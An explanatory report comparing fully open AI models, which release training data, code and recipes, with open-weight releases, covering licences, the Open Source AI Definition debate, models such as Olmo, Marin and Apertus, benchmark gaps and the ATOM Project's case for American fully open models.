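# Fully open American AI models with released training data, compared with open-weight releases

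## What a model release contains and what "fully open" means

The developer of a fully open AI model publishes the trained model and everything that went into making it: the text it learned from, the training code and the settings that code used. Such models are rare. Most downloadable models, including Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the DeepSeek series, are released without their training data and are usually called open-weight models. The difference has become a policy issue in the United States. The non-profit institute Ai2 (which makes the Olmo models), the Marin project and the ATOM Project campaign all argue that the country should build fully open models too. Judging that argument requires some knowledge of how a model is made, what the process produces and which of those things a given release includes.

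### How a language model comes into being

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to predict text. The weights start out random. During training, a second program feeds in a stretch of text, and the model gives a probability to every possible next token (the unit of text a model reads, on average somewhat shorter than an English word). The training program then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more likely. It minimises the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token.

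Instella, a small model with three billion weights from the chipmaker AMD, is a useful example because the paper *Instella* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the data used at each stage of training. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the team trained the model on 4.07 trillion tokens of web pages, code and academic text from public collections, using 128 AMD chips. Each update used 1,024 passages of 4,096 tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens, so the stage took roughly 970,000 updates. A shorter second stage, which many developers call mid-training, used 58 billion tokens of selected material heavy in mathematics, code and reasoning, with the maximum step size cut to a tenth. The team ran this stage three times with different random seeds and merged the three sets of weights. The result was a base model, which continues text fluently but does not consistently answer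 questions.

Post-training teaches a base model to respond to instructions. Liu and colleagues first trained theirs on 2.3 million instructions paired with good responses. They then trained it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, using a method that makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. For a mathematical variant, they added reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a program rewards correct solutions.

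### What each stage leaves behind

Most people use "the model" to mean the final weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on private machines, fine-tune it, examine its internal activity and share copies. They cannot recover the training text from the weights, except for fragments the model has memorised. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) notes that when a developer releases only the weights, researchers often lack the data, the decisions about which data to keep, the procedure for training on human feedback and the computing set-up. It argues that outsiders cannot verify safety claims or fully understand why a model behaves as it does without the data and the post-training methods.

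The training data comes as separate datasets, one or more per stage. Researchers can search the pretraining text for questions from tests later used to evaluate the model (contamination, which inflates scores), look for a particular author's work, or remove one kind of text and retrain the model to see what changes. Without the text, they can only guess at these things from the model's behaviour. The post-training datasets are far smaller but account for much of how an assistant talks and what it refuses.

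Published training text contains only what passed the developer's filters. The code that collected, filtered and mixed the text shows what the developer removed and why, and other people can run it on a newer crawl of the web or on another language. A release can also include the training code and the recipe, which consists of the settings, the data proportions and the order of the stages. Someone with Instella's data but no recipe would have to find the right step size for each stage by trial, using a training run for each attempt.

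Checkpoints are copies of the weights saved partway through training. Researchers can use a series of them to see when an ability or a memorised passage first appeared, or to restart from the middle of a run and finish it differently with a fraction of the compute. For example, *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Swiss Apertus project took its own 2025 models, already trained on 15 trillion tokens, and trained them on another two to four trillion to handle images and audio. Logs record the error at each step, the crashes and the restarts. Meta published the logbook of its 2022 model OPT, which helps engineers plan their own runs but cannot replace the data.

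*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) notes that even if a developer discloses all 17 components in the Model Openness Framework, a checklist drawn from the whole life of a model, a user who follows them has no guarantee of getting identical weights. The chips in a large training run add rounded numbers in an order that can vary, which creates tiny differences that grow. Reproducing a fully open model therefore means training one that behaves much the same.

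### The range of release options

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts releases into seven levels, from most closed to most open. The first level is models that outsiders cannot use at all, such as Google's Flamingo. At the second, people can use the model only through an application (Midjourney v7). At the third, other programs can call the model through an interface, or API (Claude 4), and at the fourth, customers can also fine-tune it through the API (GPT-5). The fifth level is open-weight models, such as Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1. At the sixth, the developer adds data and code but restricts their use, as the BigScience workshop did in 2022 with its community-built model BLOOM. The seventh level has the same contents with no restrictions on use.

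The scale is helpful but has two weaknesses. The gap between the fifth and sixth levels is very large, and no level fits a developer who publishes the weights and most of the data. The sixth and seventh levels require the same contents and differ only in licence.

So the definitions need to depend only on what a release contains. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, but its developer withholds the training data and usually the training code. A fully open model comes with its weights, training code, recipe and the training data itself for every stage, including post-training, and usually with checkpoints. By these definitions, BLOOM is a fully open model with a restrictive licence. Lambert, a researcher who helped build Olmo, also counts it as fully open in the Harvard lecture *Open Language Models* (2026).

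Ai2's Olmo 3.1 meets the definition because its release includes everything another team would need to reproduce it, except the computers. The European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* entry lists the base model's training data as a pretraining mix of 5.5 trillion tokens and two later mixes of 100 billion each, all downloadable. Post-training has separate datasets for worked examples, preferences and reinforcement learning. The weights of both the base model and the finished one are public, the training code is in two documented repositories, and a long paper covers data, training and evaluation.

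### Licences

Whether someone may use a model depends on its licence, which is separate from whether the developer has disclosed how the model was made. Treating the two as one thing causes a good deal of confusion. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025 under Apache 2.0, one of the most permissive licences, but did not release the training data. BLOOM's data is open to inspection, but its licence restricts use.

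Lambert divides current licences into permissive and custom ones. Permissive licences (MIT for DeepSeek, Apache 2.0 for Qwen and gpt-oss) let people use, modify, sell and redistribute a model as long as they keep the licence notice. The Linux Foundation's OpenMDW, from 2025, extends similar terms to weights, data and code together, which older software licences were not written to cover. Custom licences add conditions, and Lambert insists that they are not open-source licences. Some set a revenue threshold. For example, a company that sells access to Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, needs a separate agreement once its revenue exceeds $20 million. Others require branding, such as "Built with Llama", or forbid certain uses. Courts have not yet tested many of these terms.

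Amazon's newest model, Ergo, falls short of "fully open" on both training data and licence. Amazon (2026) announced it on 1 December as a "fully open-weights model", which is easy to mishear as "fully open", though "fully" describes only the weights. In the announcement, Amazon offers customers the weights to download and run or customise, which is a real benefit, but does not promise to release the training data. The download page lists the licence as Amazon's own "open-weight" licence. According to KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), the terms are more generous than that name suggests but do not amount to open source.

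Amazon chose an accurate word, but *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) describes developers marketing models under restrictive licences as "open source", a practice it calls "openwashing".

### The Open Source AI Definition

One organisation has tried to settle what "open source" should mean here. The Open Source Initiative, which has looked after the definition of open source software since 1998, published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. It starts from four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose, to study it, to modify it and to share it. For ordinary software those freedoms depend on having the source code, because source code is the form in which a programmer would choose to make changes. The Definition names three things that play this part for a machine-learning system:

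- the parameters, including the weights
- the complete code used to process the data, train the system and run it
- "data information", detailed enough "so that a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system"

Data information is a description of all the data, including any the developer cannot share. It must cover where the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. It must also list which data is public, which is obtainable from third parties (possibly for a fee), and where to get it.

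The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* sorts training data into four classes. Data that anyone may copy and reshare "must be shared". Developers must identify data that is merely public on the web, as well as data that is for sale, and explain how to get it. They must describe data that nobody may share, such as patient records, well enough that a hospital could assemble a matching set from its own patients. The Definition itself requires developers only to list public data, so the duty to share is clearer in the FAQ than in the document they have to satisfy.

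The main reason not to require developers to release training data is legal. All Things Open notes that copyright exceptions in the European Union let developers train on text but do not let them redistribute it, so a rule requiring publication would exclude models that were trained lawfully. *Explaining the concept of Data information*, an Open Source Initiative post on an earlier draft, gives the example of EleutherAI's Pythia models. They were trained on an open dataset, the Pile, which was taken down after an allegation of copyright infringement, although sharing it appears to be legal in Japan. If open source status required the data, it would be unclear whether Pythia was open source only in Japan, or whether it stopped being open source on the day of the takedown. The post adds that companies that hide their data may well have used the same contested text and are much harder to sue,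 so a strict rule would burden the developers who behave best. Privacy is another reason, since people interviewed for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) warned that models often learn from personal or sensitive material that nobody should put online.

The organisation also argues that people who modify a model start from the weights and train further, and rarely go back to its training text. The volunteer groups who worked on the Definition ranked the training and data-processing code above the data.

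Critics object that this definition allows training data to stay secret. Schneier argues in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* that such a definition makes no sense, because for a neural network "the training data is the source code". Kühn (2024), writing for the Software Freedom Conservancy in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”*, objects that the public cannot reproduce the scientific process behind a system without its training sets. According to Kühn, the Initiative did not require training data because it saw no point in a definition that no existing system could meet. That reason applies only to a very strict rule, since Pythia and Olmo were both trained on datasets their makers had put online, and both passed the Initiative's own trial of the Definition. Their makers were not certain, however, that they were allowed to share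 the text. Kühn says he does not know where the line should fall. He thinks a good answer may take a decade, and he wanted the document issued as recommendations in the meantime. A year later, FOSS Force (2025) found that two prominent critics, Amanda Brock and Bruce Perens, were still unpersuaded.

Much of the disagreement is about what "modify" means. Someone who wants to adapt a model to legal drafting needs weights and code, and the Initiative is right about that case. Someone who wants to find out why a model repeats a falsehood, and to retrain it without the cause, needs the training text. The Initiative acknowledges in its FAQ that data is important for studying a system, and study is one of the four freedoms, so the critics have the better case on this point. The legal argument still stands, however. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness*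 (2024) is about right that the Definition's main value is its clear stance on what is not open source AI, and that data sharing remains contentious.

In practice, "open source AI" in the Initiative's sense is a weaker claim than "fully open". A German model, Soofi S, falls between the two. According to *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), other people can reconstruct about 99% of its training mixture from public sources. The rest is Genios, a commercially licensed corpus that the developers are not allowed to redistribute. They plan to release weights, checkpoints, code and an exact account of every source, and they state that the model meets the Definition. Because of Genios, the model is just short of fully open, and it would fail a stricter European proposal that would require every training token to be redistributable.

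### Hard cases

NVIDIA's Nemotron models also come close to being fully open. Briski (2026), in *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe’s Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries*, describes them as "open language models, datasets and recipes", which is accurate but incomplete. Lambert uses Nemotron as his prime example of a model in between, because NVIDIA releases a good amount of the data and keeps some. Researchers can show contamination by finding a test question in the published data, but finding nothing is only weak evidence against it, since the question may be in the data NVIDIA kept. Nemotron therefore counts as open-weight with a large partial data release. That release is still valuable, and the Soofi S team built much of their training mixture on it.

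Ai2 made Tülu 3 405B by post-training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and released the data, code and recipe for that stage. Lambert lists Tülu 3 among fully open work, which is correct for the post-training. But Meta has not released the pretraining text, which is nearly all the text the model was trained on, so the 405B model as a whole is open-weight. For *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), annotators graded how far developers disclose their training data, and were told to judge a derived model only by the data its makers had added. Tülu 3 405B would do very well under that rule. Choices like this can greatly change the reported share of models with open data.

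Some developers publish directions to their training data instead of the data itself. This should count as releasing the data if an outsider can use the directions to obtain the same tokens today. Xu and colleagues publish the Apertus data largely as a list of downloadable datasets, with the version and licence of each. Anyone who follows the list gets the same text, so the data is published for every practical purpose. A list of web addresses is weaker because pages change and disappear, and the Open Source Initiative warns that such data degrades as links break. A recipe (filtering code plus the name of a public crawl) works as long as the crawl stays up and the code still runs. A model can therefore pass the test one year and fail it the next, as Pythia did when the Pile was taken down.

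Models are now commonly trained on text that other models wrote. Liu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model, to help make 28.5 million tokens of Instella's second training stage, about 0.05% of that stage. They had Qwen turn school mathematics problems into short Python programs, then changed the numbers and ran the programs to compute new answers. Anyone can download the same Qwen model and repeat the process. The same stage also uses UltraChat, a public set of conversations generated with OpenAI's ChatGPT, a closed model that OpenAI can change or withdraw. Instella still counts as fully open because the conversations remain available to read and train on. But nobody outside OpenAI can regenerate them under altered conditions or trace an odd habit in them to its source. Outsiders can't trace such habits in Qwen's output either, because Alibaba has not published Qwen's training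 data. Instella's full openness therefore covers its own training data, but not the data used to train the models that helped generate it.

Apertus has the opposite problem, because its data is open but its weights are gated. Before downloading them, a user has to accept an acceptable-use policy, and the project keeps a record so that it can send updates to people who deploy the model. Xu and colleagues define full openness as the release of weights, data, code, recipes and "values", the last being a published charter of how the model should behave. Anyone who accepts the policy can download the weights, and the gate hides nothing about how the project made the model, so Apertus counts as fully open here. Whether it reaches the seventh level of Bengio and colleagues' scale is more debatable, because the acceptable-use policy fits awkwardly with the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no restrictions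 on use.

### Scores and current models

Because many models fall between open-weight and fully open, several groups grade openness instead of ruling yes or no. The Model Openness Framework has three tiers, and the highest, "open science", requires all 17 components. The European Open Source AI Index checks a dozen items, from base-model data to the licence; its August 2026 listing began with YuLan-Mini from China, Apertus, BLOOMZ and Olmo. Artificial Analysis (2025), a benchmarking firm, launched an Openness Index on which Olmo led with 89 and NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B v2 scored 67. It separates availability (whether people can get and use the model) from transparency (whether they know how it was made), much like the distinction between licence and disclosure. A total score still blurs that distinction, since a developer can gain points for a good technical report while withholding the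 training text, and documentation can't replace the data for most purposes that need it.

The table is current as of early December 2026. NVIDIA's current generation is Nemotron 3 and 3.5, and it expects the first Nemotron 4 model in early 2027. The licence shown for Nemotron is the one NVIDIA lists for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning.

| Model | Weights | Training data | Training code and recipe | Licence | Class |
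|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 (Ai2, US) | Yes | Yes, all stages | Yes | Apache 2.0 | Fully open |
| Apertus 1.5 (Switzerland) | Yes, gated | Yes, all stages | Yes | Apache 2.0, plus a use policy | Fully open |
| Nemotron 3.5 (NVIDIA, US) | Yes | Much, not all | Recipes and tools | OpenMDW 1.1 | Open-weight, partial data |
| Tülu 3 405B (Ai2, on Meta's weights, US) | Yes | Post-training only | Post-training only | Meta's Llama terms | Open-weight, open post-training |
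| gpt-oss (OpenAI, US) | Yes | No | No | Apache 2.0 | Open-weight |
| Ergo (Amazon, US) | Yes | None announced | None announced | Amazon's own | Open-weight |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot, China) | Yes | No | No | Kimi K3's is custom, with a revenue gate | Open-weight |

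## The fully open models that exist and how far they trail

Only a few groups build fully open language models, and most of their models are small compared with the leading open-weight ones. The main builders in the United States are Ai2, Marin and AMD. The Swiss Apertus project is a useful comparison because its makers set themselves strict rules about which data they may use.

### The models

Ai2 released Olmo 3 in late 2025 in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (essentially, weights). Olmo 3.1, the larger model with more post-training, followed within weeks. Its base model was trained on about 5.7 trillion tokens. The reasoning version scored 78.8% on AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition for American school students, when Xu and colleagues tested it alongside their own Apertus models. Ai2 announced four further releases for the week of 30 November 2026, none of them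 a larger Olmo: a family of small language models, agents for research and for browsing the web, and a model that handles images.

Ai2's small family, Olmicro, has five base models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, all built with the same design and recipe, according to *Introducing Olmicro*. Ai2 published the data, the code and 1,707 checkpoints. It intends Olmicro to succeed Pythia, a 2023 family. Researchers still use Pythia heavily, even though its largest model does no better than guessing on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The largest Olmicro averages 56.5 on Ai2's test suite after training on 5.27 trillion tokens. SmolLM3, a slightly larger model from Hugging Face, averages 56.7 after training on 11.2 trillion. A laboratory with one eight-chip server can repeat the smallest Olmicro's pretraining in about a day.

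Marin began at Stanford in 2024, and its full-time engineers now work for Open Athena, a non-profit. Its current models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Snowball, whose first version was released on 29 October 2026, has 67 billion parameters, of which about 2 billion are active, and was trained on 10 trillion tokens. The other model has 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that this model finished pretraining on 18 trillion tokens on 5 November 2026. It can't be fairly compared with assistants such as Kimi or Ergo until it has been post-trained.

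AMD's Instella-MoE, a larger relative of the three-billion-parameter Instella, is a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, 2.8 billion of them active, pretrained on 7.1 trillion tokens (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026, *Instella-MoE Technical Report*). AMD published the weights from six stages of training, along with the settings, data mixtures and code. The pretraining text comes largely from NVIDIA's Nemotron collections, and most of the later stages use datasets that Ai2 made for Olmo 3.

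Apertus 1.5 comes in 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter sizes and accepts images, audio and up to 262,144 tokens of input at once. Its developers removed pages whose owners had opted out of crawling, even if they opted out after the crawl. During training they also left random tokens out of the prediction target, which makes it hard for the model to memorise passages word for word. The 8-billion model follows instructions very well, scoring 87.1% on the IFEval test against 84.3% for Alibaba's slightly larger Qwen3.5 9B. Apertus is weak at mathematics, and the 70-billion model scored only 21.7% on AIME 2025 with its reasoning mode on, against 78.8% for the smaller Olmo 3.1.

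| Model | Parameters (active per token) | Training tokens | What the developer publishes | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 (Ai2) | 32B | 5.7T | Weights, checkpoints, data, code | Post-trained |
| Olmicro (Ai2) | 275M to 2.7B | Up to 5.27T | Weights, 1,707 checkpoints, data, code | Base models |
| Snowball v0.1 (Marin) | 67B (2B) | 10T | Weights, checkpoints, data recipe, code, full development record | Post-trained |
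| Marin 535B | 535B (23B) | 18T | Live logs, data recipe and code during the run | Pretraining finished November 2026 |
| Instella-MoE (AMD) | 16B (2.8B) | 7.1T, plus about 0.3T in later stages | Weights at six stages, data mixtures, code | Post-trained |
| Apertus 1.5 (Switzerland) | 8B and 70B | About 19T and 17T | Weights (gated), checkpoints, data, code | Post-trained |

Marin's data recipe points to datasets that anyone can download, as the Apertus list does.

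### Marin's practice of developing in public

Most fully open developers publish their logs and checkpoints once a model is finished, but Marin publishes them during training. Anyone can follow the 535B run's error on a dashboard and read about the team's design debates and failed experiments on GitHub. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, acknowledges that the team guessed the settings for an earlier model, Marin 32B, and that the project's one full-time engineer had to help change its design partway through training after the error began to jump.

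The practice has begun to attract outside help. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) describes a public map of more than 100 post-trained variants of Snowball, with the data, code and reasons for each. The released version is the last in a chain of 14 models, most of which got worse on at least one test. A conventional release would have included only that last model. Researchers at Berkeley and at the Jülich supercomputing centre contributed improved versions of Snowball and training tools, the first substantial work on Marin by people outside Stanford and Open Athena.

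Marin also publishes forecasts before large runs. The team trains a series of small models with the same design, plots how their loss (the prediction error that training minimises) falls as computing power grows, and extends the curve to the size of the full run. Huxiu's *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026) reports that the forecast for the 535B model used four small models of 1.6 to 27.7 billion parameters, which together used about 1% of the final run's computing power. In *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched*, Open Athena (2026) announced a predicted score on Paloma, a test of how well a model predicts text from many sources, based on runs 300 times smaller. Open Athena called the prediction a lower bound on performance because the team expected to improve the model during training.

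A forecast of this kind is a test because a developer that has named its number and measure in advance can't quietly drop a disappointing run or switch to a more flattering measure. Forecasting also encourages engineers to use designs they understand. Dial writes that the team kept close to the architecture of two earlier runs because any large departure would have invalidated the evidence that the design was stable. The small runs also exposed faults, including a numerical error that, in roughly one run out of ten, made a group of weights collapse about once in 10,000 steps. The full run took about 390,000 steps, so an affected run would have hit the error repeatedly.

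The forecast for the 535B model looks sound so far, but the evidence is early. On 3 September, about two weeks into the run, Hall wrote that training was "lining up with our predictions". The run then finished almost four weeks ahead of the announced date of 1 December. The proper check is the final Paloma score, not the training curve alone, because the team changed the mix of data partway through, and an easier mix lowers the loss without making a better model. Dial gives the same reason for not comparing Snowball's loss with that of an earlier run, whose data contained less code.

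Marin's earlier forecasts are stronger evidence. Snowball and a 129-billion-parameter model both finished within 1% of their target loss, with no sudden jumps in error. Predictions based on Delphi, a series of simpler models, were accurate to within 0.2% for runs 300 times larger. If loss falls with about the 0.05 power of compute, as early scaling studies found, a 1% error in loss is equivalent to roughly a fifth of the training compute. The forecasts are still accurate enough to show whether a run is going wrong.

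Predicting a model's loss is easier than predicting what it can do. Ai2 tried to predict the latter with Olmicro, and a line fitted to the four smaller models predicted the largest model's average test score to within 0.3 points. However, the largest model is only about twice the size of the next largest, so this is little evidence that such predictions would hold across a 300-fold jump.

### Fully open models against open-weight models

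In Marin's own published estimate, Feuer puts Snowball nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. The estimate depends on the average ranks of Snowball and its peers across every test in a published evaluation policy. Snowball's average rank is 8.13 and that of OpenAI's gpt-oss is 8.93 (lower is better), but a gap must be at least 4.14 to be statistically reliable, so the tests show no reliable difference between the two. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, almost fifteen months before Snowball, which matches the upper end of the range. Snowball is probably also too close to some newer models to separate statistically, which would explain the lower end.

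The estimate is somewhat credible, since Marin had no reason to make itself look worse, but it applies only to models of Snowball's size. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo are many times larger, so the gap between any finished fully open model and the best open-weight model of any size must be greater.

Xu and colleagues compared fully open and open-weight models in more detail by running them through the same tests. The table shows the base models' average scores, in per cent.

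| Base model | Language understanding | Knowledge | Reasoning, mathematics and code | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B (fully open) | 67.7 | 51.5 | 67.5 | 46.4 |
| Marin 32B (fully open) | 68.9 | 49.7 | 57.8 | 45.1 |
| Apertus 1.5 70B (fully open) | 69.8 | 47.3 | 58.3 | 52.3 |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B (open-weight, partial data) | 67.1 | 58.0 | 76.0 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3.5 27B (open-weight) | 73.3 | 67.7 | 82.8 | 53.6 |

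The best fully open model in the table is within four points of Qwen on everyday language understanding and on languages other than English, but Qwen leads by 15 points or more on knowledge and on reasoning. Qwen also has fewer parameters than any of the fully open models. The gap remains after post-training. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B scored 72.1% with reasoning mode off and Olmo 3.1 scored 35.3%. The best fully open result was 54.2%, from K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model from the Abu Dhabi university MBZUAI.

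If anything, these figures understate the gap, because Qwen3.5 was already out of date. Xu and colleagues used the newer Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8 elsewhere in the same project. Some scores also look like testing errors. For example, K2-V2 got 88.1% on MMLU but only 31.1% on a simple instruction-following test, which is hard to believe of a working assistant.

Among small models, fully open releases nearly match open-weight ones. Liu and colleagues report an average of 76.7 for the base version of Instella-MoE, against 79.5 for Qwen3.5 4B and 70.1 for Olmo 3 7B. The finished reasoning model averages 73.2, against 69.7 for Qwen. This lead is less certain than the base-model comparison because the team labels Gemma's scores, but not Qwen's, as obtained with reasoning on, so Qwen may have answered without reasoning first. Even so, Qwen scored higher on general knowledge and science questions.

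Scores from different teams should not be ranked together. Xu and colleagues measured the reasoning version of Olmo 3 7B at 27.2% on GPQA, while Liu and colleagues measured it at 45.5%. The model and the test have the same names in both reports, and the 18-point difference comes from how each team ran the test.

### Open-weight models against closed models

Open-weight models also trail closed ones. Lambert (2026), in *Podcast #21*, says this gap is usually measured by counting the time since a closed model first beat the open-weight model's score on an index. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this with Artificial Analysis scores and found that on 3 December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days.

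Other estimates are similar. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an average lag of about four months from the research group Epoch AI. Mozilla's own estimate is 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lag means they can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as open models can. This ratio is more useful than the number of months to someone choosing a model. The gap doesn't matter for an hour-long job, which both kinds of model can do, but it matters a lot for a job near the limit.

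Measuring the lag in months shows the order in which models reached a given level and roughly when, but it is a poor measure of how much better one model is than another. Lambert gives Ergo a score of about 38 and Kimi one in the low 40s, so a difference of a few points on the index becomes a lag of 84 days. The lag also depends on release dates, since it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, then drops at once. It counts only closed models that the public can use, although the leading laboratories have stronger unreleased ones.

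Trends in the count are even less reliable. In June 2026, Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extended a shrinking gap on one index until it reached zero on the date in the title. The forecast was partly a joke, and when Dborin repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag was flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka's figure for the best open-weight model was 93 days. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against using a single set of benchmarks for all years, because benchmarks suit the period they were made in. Old tests become too easy to separate the leaders, so a gap can seem to close only because the test has no hard questions left.

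Marin's and Raschka's gaps can't be added to measure how far fully open models trail closed ones, because Marin's figure compares models of similar size, Raschka's compares the best models of any size, and the two use different tests. The distance to the closed leaders is probably longer than the sum of 12 to 18 months, since the largest finished fully open models are far smaller than Kimi.

### How much of the gap comes from openness itself

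Developers of fully open models can train only on data that they can publish or point to, and they usually have less money than their rivals. The effects of these two handicaps are hard to separate, and the available evidence is indirect, because nobody has trained the same model twice on the same budget, once with private data and once without.

Using only open data does not seem to be much of a disadvantage when it comes to pretraining text. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) reports that Marin started with 25.25 trillion tokens from 152 open datasets. Removing duplicates took out 2.13 trillion, and removing passages that overlapped with test questions took out another 14 billion, leaving about 23 trillion tokens for a run that needed 18 trillion. Most of the total comes from a handful of laboratories, so the supply depends on their continuing to share. The opt-out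 rule used for Apertus, which respects website owners' wishes, removes only about 2% of one large collection of web pages with images. However, closed developers may hold books and licensed archives that an open developer could not lawfully republish, and outsiders can't tell how much those help.

Post-training data is much scarcer than pretraining data. Hall (2026), in *There is no posttraining data commons*, argues that developers got lucky with pretraining because people had spent decades putting text online for other reasons. Modern post-training instead needs tasks that a model can attempt thousands of times from the same starting point. Each task has four parts: a world that can be reset, a goal, tools, and a grader that decides whether the model succeeded. Hardly anyone records their work in that form. Programmers come closest, because they save old versions of their code, describe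 the problems they fix, and write automatic tests.

Even in programming, few candidate tasks turn out to be usable. Hall traces how SWE-bench, a well-known set of coding tasks, was built from about 90,000 proposed code changes in 12 projects. Only 11,407 had a clear goal and a test that could grade a solution. About 80% of those would not run, often because nobody could rebuild the software as it had been at the time, which left 2,294 tasks. OpenAI later hired 93 programmers to check 1,699 of them, and they flagged more than two thirds as unfair, vague or otherwise faulty. OpenAI kept 500, and a later audit found that about a sixth of those were broken too. At these rates, fewer than one proposed change in a hundred becomes a sound task. Hall concludes that producing this data is more like manufacturing than collecting.

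Manufacturing costs money, so part of the shortage is a budget problem. Openness makes it worse. Feuer notes that other new laboratories buy closed datasets from brokers, and a fully open developer cannot do that if the seller forbids publication. Open developers also have less incentive to pay for good tasks, because they have to share them with everyone, including competitors, while a company that buys 10,000 for its own use gains an edge. Lambert (2026) says in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* that full post-training is quickly moving out of reach of groups without large resources, as pretraining did around 2023, and that money and commitment could solve this. Lambert runs a new non-profit for post-training and so has an interest in that conclusion, but Hall's numbers support it.

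Sharing also partly offsets the cost, since one group's spending helps the next. AMD combined Ai2's post-training data with some of NVIDIA's and produced a model that slightly outscored Ai2's Olmo 3 7B on average. Ai2 is also trying to make tasks more cheaply. Its *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, from 1 December 2026, presents a four-billion-parameter research agent trained entirely in simulated search environments, which a program generates and researchers can own outright. If this approach works outside web search, the shortage should ease.

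But missing tasks cannot explain the whole gap. Qwen's lead of 15 points or more in the table is between base models, which have not had post-training in the usual sense, although developers now mix some worked problems into the last part of pretraining. Openness also cannot explain why Apertus 70B is nine points behind Olmo 32B on reasoning, since both are fully open. Xu and colleagues mention two other causes. The first version of the 70B model probably learned in steps that were too small, and the team trained the new version on half the tokens it had planned, to free computers for its next project.

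Several results suggest that budget matters more than openness. When Feuer adjusts the rankings for computing power, Snowball has the best average rank in its group, although its lead over the runner-up is not statistically reliable and Feuer calls the method immature. Nemotron, whose developer is much richer and publishes much of its data, beats Olmo by 6.5 points on knowledge and 8.5 on reasoning. Nemotron's reasoning average leaves out one hard mathematics test, which raises its score. The gap is small at the size of Instella-MoE, where a modest budget can produce a good model. On this evidence, smaller budgets probably account for most of the gap in base models, and openness itself hurts performance mostly in post-training.

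Marin's 535B model should make the cause of the gap clearer. Its training run used about 2.7 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, more than twenty times as many as Snowball's, under the same rules about data. If the base model comes close to open-weight models of its size but the finished assistant does not, the shortage of tasks is the more likely cause. If the base model is already far behind, the cause must be the pretraining data, the methods or still too little compute.

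## The ATOM Project's argument, premise by premise

If smaller budgets explain most of the gap, the obvious remedy is to find someone to pay for larger fully open models. The ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models) tries to do that. Nathan Lambert started it in August 2025 as a campaign, and it trains no models itself. He announced it in *Towards American Truly Open Models*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, where he called it a "community movement" and wrote that he was neither raising money nor founding an organisation.

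The campaign asks mainly for computing power. In the first text, Lambert called for at least one American laboratory that trains open models on 10,000 or more leading GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing. The ATOM Project later changed this to "multiple labs" on its website, though Lambert's first text had already mentioned several clusters and research centres. He wanted leading models within 6 to 12 months. A team of fifty to a few hundred people would build a model with 200 billion to more than 600 billion parameters, along with smaller related models, some small enough to run on a phone.

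Lambert has a stake in the outcome. He co-led the Olmo models at Ai2, advises Arcee (an American start-up that trains open-weight models) and runs Trillium Labs, a post-training non-profit that he co-founded and that launched in October 2026. The signatories include the heads of Ai2 and Hugging Face and a research director at NVIDIA, so some of the people asking for such models would also build them. Lambert also prepared testimony for Congress, and Interconnects published an expanded version in September 2026.

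Lambert does not number the steps of the argument, but it rests on six premises:

1. Open models are the raw material of AI research.
2. The United States has lost its lead in them.
3. Research follows the models it builds on, so leadership in research will move abroad as well.
4. A country gains from making such models at home.
5. Only concentrated investment can produce leading ones.
6. The models should come with their training data.

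### Open models as raw material

A researcher with a new idea about training needs a model to test it on, but companies that sell API access rarely allow more than light fine-tuning. Lambert therefore calls open weights and data the "core currency" of recent research. He notes that reports on good open models quickly collect thousands of citations. He also argues that closed laboratories spend most of their effort on the next product, while outsiders can work on ideas that may take two, five or ten years to produce results.

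His best example is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program grades the model's answers. Lambert (2026) points out in *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* that the name comes from the Tülu 3 paper. Researchers elsewhere could adopt the method immediately because they had models to train with it.

Lambert's historical examples are weaker because they show the value of publishing methods, which a laboratory can do without releasing a model. He credits open research with ChatGPT and with the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. But Google shared the Transformer by publishing the idea, and OpenAI has never released ChatGPT's weights. Lambert also concedes that much important research now happens inside closed companies.

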